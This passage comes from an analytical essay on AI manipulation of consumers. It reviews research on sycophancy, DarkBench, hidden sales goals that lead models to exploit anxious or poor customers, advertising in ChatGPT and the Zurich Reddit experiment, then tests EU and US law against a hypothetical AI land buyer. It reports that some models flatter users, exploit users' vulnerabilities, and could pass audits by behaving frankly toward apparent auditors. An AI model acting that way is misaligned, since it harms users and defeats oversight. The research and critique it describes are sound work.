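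Training on approval can go wrong in a similar way. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the AI to score well with that model. If the raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the AI learns to agree. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits Mrinank Sharma and colleagues with tracing sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, to this process. Both the raters and the models trained on their judgements favoured agreeable answers over correct ones.

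*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Williams and colleagues that models trained on user feedback learn to target the users who are most open to manipulation. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of users approve of a frank answer. Flattery raises approval to 90% among the 10% of users who are susceptible to it, but lowers approval to 40% among the rest. A system that flatters everybody gets 45% approval, one that flatters nobody gets 60%, and one that flatters only the susceptible gets 63%. Training for approval therefore favours the third system, if it can tell which users are susceptible. An auditor who posed as an ordinary user would get a frank answer from that system and find nothing wrong.

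The effects could build up over a long relationship. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) warns that a user's preferences may shift towards whatever the system can easily satisfy. This would resemble version D of the plot sale, but happen slowly and without planning. The paper argues that a developer who profits from engagement and also controls the system's training, personality and memory has a conflict of interest, like a trustee who could gain from managing someone's money badly. Correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, because the developer faces the same temptation in every later decision.

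If no person or machine intended such a system to manipulate anyone, whether it does so depends on which philosophical account of manipulation we accept, but the user loses the same time and money whichever account is right.

### DarkBench and its successors

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early test of language models for these habits, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 660 prompts written partly with the help of language models. Three of the tested models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also judged whether each reply contained the dark pattern its prompt was meant to elicit. Each judge therefore rated some of its own company's models, and Google's judge found less brand bias in Google's models than the other two judges did.

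| Category | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rewording it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
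| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

Kran and colleagues found dark patterns in an average of 48% of test conversations, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. They designed the prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the average doesn't show how often these occur in ordinary conversations. It also includes harmful generation, which has little to do with manipulation, since a model that writes misinformation on request is doing what its user wants. The comparison between models is more informative. Models from the same company had similar scores, which suggests that developers' choices make a difference.

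Kran and colleagues could not test the private instructions companies add to their chatbots, and later work suggests that this is a serious gap. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined more than 1,000 turns of conversation and found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced users' delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did and was better at referring them to outside help. However, ChatGPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. The study also found differences between the public chat product and the version programmers use, and between tests of nominally the same model at different times, so an audit describes only one version of a product over a short period.

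An auditor's small choices can affect a test's result as much as the model does. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* re-examined a sycophancy test in which a scripted user disputes the model's answer. Moving an instruction from the user's objection to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models. Such benchmarks also cannot show whether manipulation succeeds, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, because success requires a person to change her mind and the tests have no human participants.

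### A sales goal the customer cannot see

Jiang and colleagues tested a case between spontaneous manipulation and manipulation on command. They told AI assistants what to sell but, in the basic version, not how to sell it. Businesses can easily set up such an assistant, and AI chatbots from outside suppliers already run on more than 10,000 websites.

The study's 540 scenarios each involved an invented company, a customer and two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 voucher for an airline passenger. The researchers first recorded which option a model recommended when it had no goal, and then told it to promote the other one. The customer also revealed something about herself, for example that money was extremely tight or, in a matched message, that it was not an issue. One model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal, but with the hidden goal it cited the passenger's tight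 finances as a reason to take the voucher, which was worth $270 less.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. The nine open-source models steered customers towards the chosen option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without a goal. The researchers measured how much the goal increased a model's use of the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. To measure targeting, they compared this increase between the vulnerable customer and her matched opposite. In the open-source models, the increase was 10 percentage points larger for customers short of money and 7 points larger for anxious ones. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these groups. They mostly promised anxious customers relief, and told those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment.

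Models did not always put more pressure on vulnerable customers. They exploited a customer's lack of knowledge less than another customer's expertise, and whether a customer had anyone to talk to made no difference. Of the recent models, GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in about a third of its replies, but was less likely to exploit money worries than financial security. The newest Gemini model targeted both anxious and poorer customers more than the open-source models did. Newer models are therefore not automatically better, but a developer can build one that mostly refuses to push a hidden goal.

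The customers were invented, and each sent only one message, so nobody knows how many real passengers would have taken the voucher. Two language models labelled the replies, and they agreed much less about whether a reply exploited the customer than about whether it pushed an option.

Jiang and colleagues also trained software to find exploitative replies. Given the customer's message and the reply, it told exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk 83% of the time. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the software was much worse at telling whether a company had ordered the push, scoring between 53 and 61 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding examples of hidden goals to its training raised the lower score to 84, but an auditor cannot collect examples of every way to hide a goal.

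### Advertising inside assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest plans. The company promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, that it would label them and keep them separate, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It chooses advertisements using the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats, but says that advertisers cannot see either. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), advertisements may not appear near topics such as health and politics, and by August the scheme had reached countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan.

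If OpenAI keeps answers separate from advertising, its policy avoids the most effective method that Salvi and colleagues tested, in which the AI itself argued for sponsored books. But the policy is a promise and does not show that the answers are separate. OpenAI reports that the advertisements have not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because people may go on trusting an assistant that steers them. Fewer than a quarter of Salvi and colleagues' participants noticed any bias when the AI was openly pushing sponsored books. A better test would ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertising and compare the answers.

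The separation between advertisements and answers may also become harder to maintain. OpenAI has suggested that users may soon be able to ask an advertisement questions directly before they buy. The system would then be answering questions about a product that someone hopes to sell. Other designs would drop the separation altogether. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), for example, explores ways to place advertisements within the answers.

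*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that users could stop twelve models from favouring sponsored products, except harmful ones, by adding a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words). This helps only users who know to make the request, and those who don't suspect favouritism have no reason to make it.

### The Change My View experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure whether an AI could change the minds of people who didn't know they were talking to one, which none of these audits did. They ran the experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their AI accounts broke the forum's rules by posting more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that they were AI. Some posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed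 to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In their draft paper, the researchers claimed that the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and they and many academics condemned it. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and people who wrote about painful subjects had received invented testimony in reply. The researchers answered that they had checked each comment for harm and that disclosure would have ruined the study. Reddit threatened legal action, the university warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish.

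The claimed success rate would be unreliable even if the experiment had been ethical. The paper never went through peer review, so outsiders have not properly checked its data. The draft compared the AI with ordinary commenters, who were not randomly assigned to posts and may have made little effort. Posters lose nothing by giving a delta and may give one to reward courtesy as well as a good argument. Most importantly, some of the AI's comments relied on false life stories. A poster who believes he is hearing from a rape victim may change his mind because of who seems to be speaking, and the study had no human commenters telling similar lies for comparison. The randomised experiments are much better evidence that AI can out-persuade people.

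### From a system's behaviour to one person's choice

Suppose auditors find that an AI buyer mentions owners' debts whenever the owners reveal them. This finding about the buyer's behavior may be enough to require the company to change it. An owner who wants her plot back needs to show how that behavior affected her own decision, which is much harder.

Even an experiment on real owners would only partly help her. If 30 in 100 sold to a version of the buyer that never mentioned debts, and 45 in 100 sold to a version that did, then about 15 of those 45 sold because of the tactic, assuming it put nobody off. It might be impossible to tell from the transcripts which 15. Those 15 may still have chosen freely, since paying off a debt can be a good reason to sell. To learn more about a particular owner, an investigator would need to know what price the owner wanted before the conversation, what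 the buyer left out, and whether the owner still agreed after getting the missing facts and some time alone.

The company's incentives are easier to investigate, at least for someone with access to its records. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting AI assistants could require businesses to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look up goals that transcripts don't reveal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their systems. Developers would have to justify putting engagement ahead of users' interests. A reviewer of an AI buyer could start by checking whether its training rewarded every signature equally or gave less credit for sales that owners later regretted.

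## How consumer law tests for manipulation

A regulator who wanted to stop an AI buyer from manipulating owners would have to show that the company behind it had broken a law. Several laws are meant to distinguish manipulation from ordinary salesmanship, though their drafters had to choose wording before philosophers had agreed on a definition. Most of these laws protect people who buy from businesses. The owner of the plot is selling to a business, so they might not protect her. This section assumes that they do, in order to compare what each test counts as manipulation.

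### The average consumer

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers. To be unfair under its main test, a practice must fall short of professional diligence, which roughly means the care and honesty people can reasonably expect of a trader. It must also materially distort the average consumer's behaviour, or be likely to. A trader distorts her behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a choice she would not otherwise have made.

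Because the test refers to informed decisions, it does not ban persuasion in general. The flood survey in version A changes the owner's decision but leaves her better informed. The buyer could show true surveys to a thousand owners and persuade all of them without breaking this rule.

*The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (Legal 500, 2026) summarises the Directive's more specific rules, which the EU is proposing to move into a new law. Accurate information can be misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer. A trader also misleads consumers by leaving out material information they need, or by giving it unclearly or too late. The planned road in version B would probably count as material information.

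Other rules cover aggressive practices, such as harassment and undue influence, and a blacklist bans some tactics regardless of their effect. One banned tactic is falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush people into a decision. If the buyer in version C invented its deadline, a regulator would not have to show that the countdown had influenced anyone.

Outside the blacklist, much depends on how the law defines the average consumer. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, describes her as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A practice isn't unfair if it distorts the behaviour only of people less careful than that, as Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. To determine whether an AI would have changed the average consumer's choice, a judge would have to decide how a typical person reacts. An experiment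 such as Salvi and colleagues' would not directly show this, because the average consumer is not a statistical average.

### Can the average consumer have biases?

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered customers an insurance policy when they signed for a loan. The policy covered risks unrelated to the loan, and customers could refuse it. But the Italian competition authority argued that the bank had framed the two as a single offer, and that many customers thought they could not have one without the other. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this excessive and offered other changes, but the authority rejected them and fined it 4.7 million euros.

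The bank appealed, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, or someone with the usual human limitations. In November 2024 the Court answered that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, since a person can be reasonably observant without being perfectly rational. But even where there is a risk of bias, a practice is unfair only if it is "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

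IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, adds two points relevant to the countdown in version C. Offering a loan and insurance together does not in itself put pressure on customers, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. An authority may order a cooling-off period only after establishing that the practice is unfair, and only if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

The owner could therefore argue that the low opening offer lowered her idea of a fair price, but she would need evidence. An authority could get some by having the AI open low with a random half of owners and at a normal price with the rest. If the owners who got low opening offers accepted much less, even though those offers told them nothing about the land, this would be good evidence of distortion. Such evidence would be hard to obtain without the company's cooperation. Hinrichs and De Hert expect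 courts in different countries to disagree about how much evidence is enough.

### When every customer is outmatched

The average consumer is a useful benchmark as long as being careful makes people safer. Against a superhuman persuader, a careful owner might do no better than a careless one. A court could then treat the benchmark as a prediction of how ordinary people behave, which would make a case against the company easier to prove as its AI improves, because a trick that works on nearly everybody also works on the average consumer. Or it could treat the benchmark as a standard that people ought to meet, hold that a circumspect owner would have hired a lawyer, and leave owners who didn't hire one unprotected.

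*Compass Banca* gives more support to the first approach because the Court accepted that reasonable people have biases. Even so, outmatching a customer is not unlawful. An owner who had no chance of resisting would still have to show that the buyer had made her less able to reach an informed decision.

The average-consumer test can also miss manipulation that is tailored to one person. Suppose the AI works out that the owner feels guilty for neglecting the land her father left her, and mentions him just as she is about to refuse. The same remark would not sway most owners, so it looks harmless under the test. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive allows the benchmark to be a single person when a practice is highly personalised, but courts do not have to follow the guidance.

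According to Conventus Law, the Dutch consumer regulator has proposed adjusting the average-consumer benchmark to allow for people's limited time, attention and mental capacity. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argues that the benchmark needs no fundamental revision and recommends writing the recent case law into the new legislation instead. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objects that redefining the average consumer would "create vague standards" and upset settled law.

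The DSA Observatory (2026) would change the other condition by making it a breach of professional diligence to exploit digital asymmetry, the advantage that a business has over the people it deals with online. I think this suits a superhuman persuader better, because it focuses on what the company does with its advantage rather than on how clever its customers are. The rule would still need to define "exploit", because the buyer in version A also knows more than the owner and uses that knowledge to get her to sell.

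### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would apply directly in every member state. It would keep the Directive's main rules and add new ones for digital practices. The proposal is not yet law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions on it. In late November Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that there was no timetable for passing it. The Act would apply twelve months after coming into force.

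The most relevant new rule would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their behaviour. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. A breach would automatically count as unfair, without separate proof that the trader had fallen short of professional diligence. The proposal would also blacklist ten dark patterns, including false claims of scarcity, and let the Commission add others without new legislation. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this power but argues that it should cover offline practices too.

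A countdown clock is clearly part of an interface, but a court might not see an argument a chatbot makes, or a friendship it builds over several months, the same way. Sibony and colleagues also leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough where AI agents are involved.

One rule comes close to letting the owner set a legally binding reservation price. Businesses that use AI agents to conclude contracts would have to ask consumers, at first use, which contracts they want to confirm themselves, based on criteria such as a maximum price. An owner with a similar right could require in advance that any sale below 100,000 have her confirmation. But consumers could change their settings at any time, even while an AI was persuading them.

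Under the proposal, a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair people's judgement can also make them vulnerable. An owner who had just lost her husband might qualify, but an owner whose only disadvantage was being less skilled than the AI probably would not.

### Four elements in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. It protects people whether they are buying or selling, so it could apply to the plot sale without any pretence. Article 5(1)(a), its ban on manipulation, has four elements, and a regulator would have to establish all of them:

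1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
3. The distortion comes from appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide differently as a result.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act may prohibit a system that learned manipulative tactics by trial and error, even though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude it. The Act covers effects as well as objectives, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recognise that a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human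 feedback. A company that rewarded its AI for obtaining signatures, and ended up with one that ran countdowns, could therefore break the law without having chosen the countdowns. The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act but, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, are not binding.

The second and third elements borrow the Directive's language, so the flood survey passes again. Harm is a new requirement, and the guidelines count physical, psychological and financial harm. They consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether it can be undone. An owner who lost 30,000 because the buyer hid the road has a good case, particularly as land sales are hard to reverse. In version D she is happy with the price, so it is hard to say she has suffered any harm.

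Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be manipulative or deceptive. An AI buyer that searched for owners in desperate poverty and timed its offers for the week their rent was due might break this rule even if everything it told them was true. The listed vulnerabilities do not include weaknesses that all people share, so the rule does not protect an owner who is vulnerable only because the AI understands her so well.

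The guidelines exempt lawful persuasion, which they distinguish from manipulation by its openness and respect for people's autonomy. A lawful persuader may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but should explain what the system is trying to achieve, give relevant and accurate information, and help people evaluate that information for themselves. This is close to the ordinary idea of rational persuasion, but allows more appeal to emotion.

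Version E falls between the two descriptions. The owner cannot evaluate the buyer's argument, so the buyer has not done everything the guidelines expect of a lawful persuader. But a sound argument, sincerely made, is not obviously a manipulative or deceptive technique, and it does no harm if it leads the owner to a deal that suits her, so the ban would probably not apply.

### The two American tests

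In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anybody lost money.

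A company can deceive people by omission, especially by telling half the truth, but silence alone is not always deceptive. If the buyer in version B gave the owner what looked like a full account of the plot's prospects, leaving out the road would probably be deceptive. If it only praised its own offer, the FTC would have a weaker case. A real deadline is not deceptive, even if it rushes the owner.

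Under the unfairness test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The practice does not have to be false or misleading. For example, the FTC alleged that Amazon charged people for Prime subscriptions they did not know they had, and customers cannot reasonably avoid a charge they do not know about.

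The condition about avoiding injury could become more important as persuaders improve. Today a company could say that the owner in version C only had to close the chat window. That defense would be much weaker if nine in ten owners who opened the window sold at a loss. The FTC could argue that owners could avoid injury only by never talking to the buyer, and that this is too much to ask of anyone who wants to hear an offer. Its 1980 policy on unfairness already treats undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as selling fake cures to cancer patients, as a possible ground for action, and almost everyone would be highly susceptible to a strong enough persuader.

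### A right not to be manipulated

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further in *Manipulation* (2025) and argues for a right not to be manipulated. He understands manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. On this view, a company that tricks people out of their money has wronged them even if everything it told them was true.

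The obvious objection is that a law in these terms would be vague and would cover much ordinary advertising. A perfume advertisement may show only a handsome couple on a beach, which does little to encourage reflection. A shop that plays slow music so that customers will linger does not appeal to their deliberation either. Businesses could not tell in advance what was legal, and officials could use the law against companies they disliked.

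Sunstein takes this objection seriously and favours starting by banning specific practices, such as charging people for things they never knowingly agreed to buy. This would make the law much clearer, but a capable AI could obey every ban and find a tactic that nobody had thought to prohibit. So the EU's combination of a blacklist and a general test seems better to me. Companies know that the listed tactics are illegal, and regulators can still act against a new one if they can show that it distorts people's decisions.

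### Which sales each test would catch

The table assumes that each law covers the plot sale. As before, the buyer in version E believes its own argument.

| Test | A: flood survey | B: one-sided facts | C: low offer and countdown | D: friendship | E: argument she cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | Yes, if she needs to know about the road | Yes, if the deadline is invented; otherwise only with proof of distortion | Only if it becomes undue influence | Probably not |
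| AI Act, manipulation | No | Probably, if her loss is significant | Probably, if her loss is significant | Doubtful | Probably not |
| AI Act, vulnerability | No | Only if it exploits her age, disability or situation | Only if it exploits her age, disability or situation | Only if it exploits her age, disability or situation | Probably not |
| FTC, deception | No | Yes, if it seems to tell her everything | Only if the deadline is invented | Only if it hides its purpose | No |
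| FTC, unfairness | No | Possibly | Doubtful while she can easily leave | Doubtful | No |
| Sunstein's right | No | Probably | Probably | Only if it tricks her | No |

The tests give the same result for version A, and most of them would classify version B as manipulation. They are less effective at identifying manipulation when the buyer has told no lies, as in version C with a real deadline. The owner then has to show how the countdown affected her decision.

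Requiring harm leaves a larger gap. Suppose an AI bought every farm in a valley at the full market price, from families who had meant to stay, by befriending them and hurrying them with real deadlines. The families would have lost no money, so the AI Act and the FTC's unfairness test would offer them little protection unless a court accepted the loss of a home or a way of life as harm. The Directive requires no loss, only that a practice impair people's ability to make an informed decision and change what they decide. But the families knew the price, the deadline and the buyer, so a court might well conclude that their decisions were informed.

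An owner who won a case would not always get the land back. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by an unfair practice access to remedies that include compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. The first two keep the sale valid but make the trader pay for how it obtained the sale, which broadly fits Renzo's idea of defective consent. In version B, the owner's compensation might include a share of the value the road adds to the plot.
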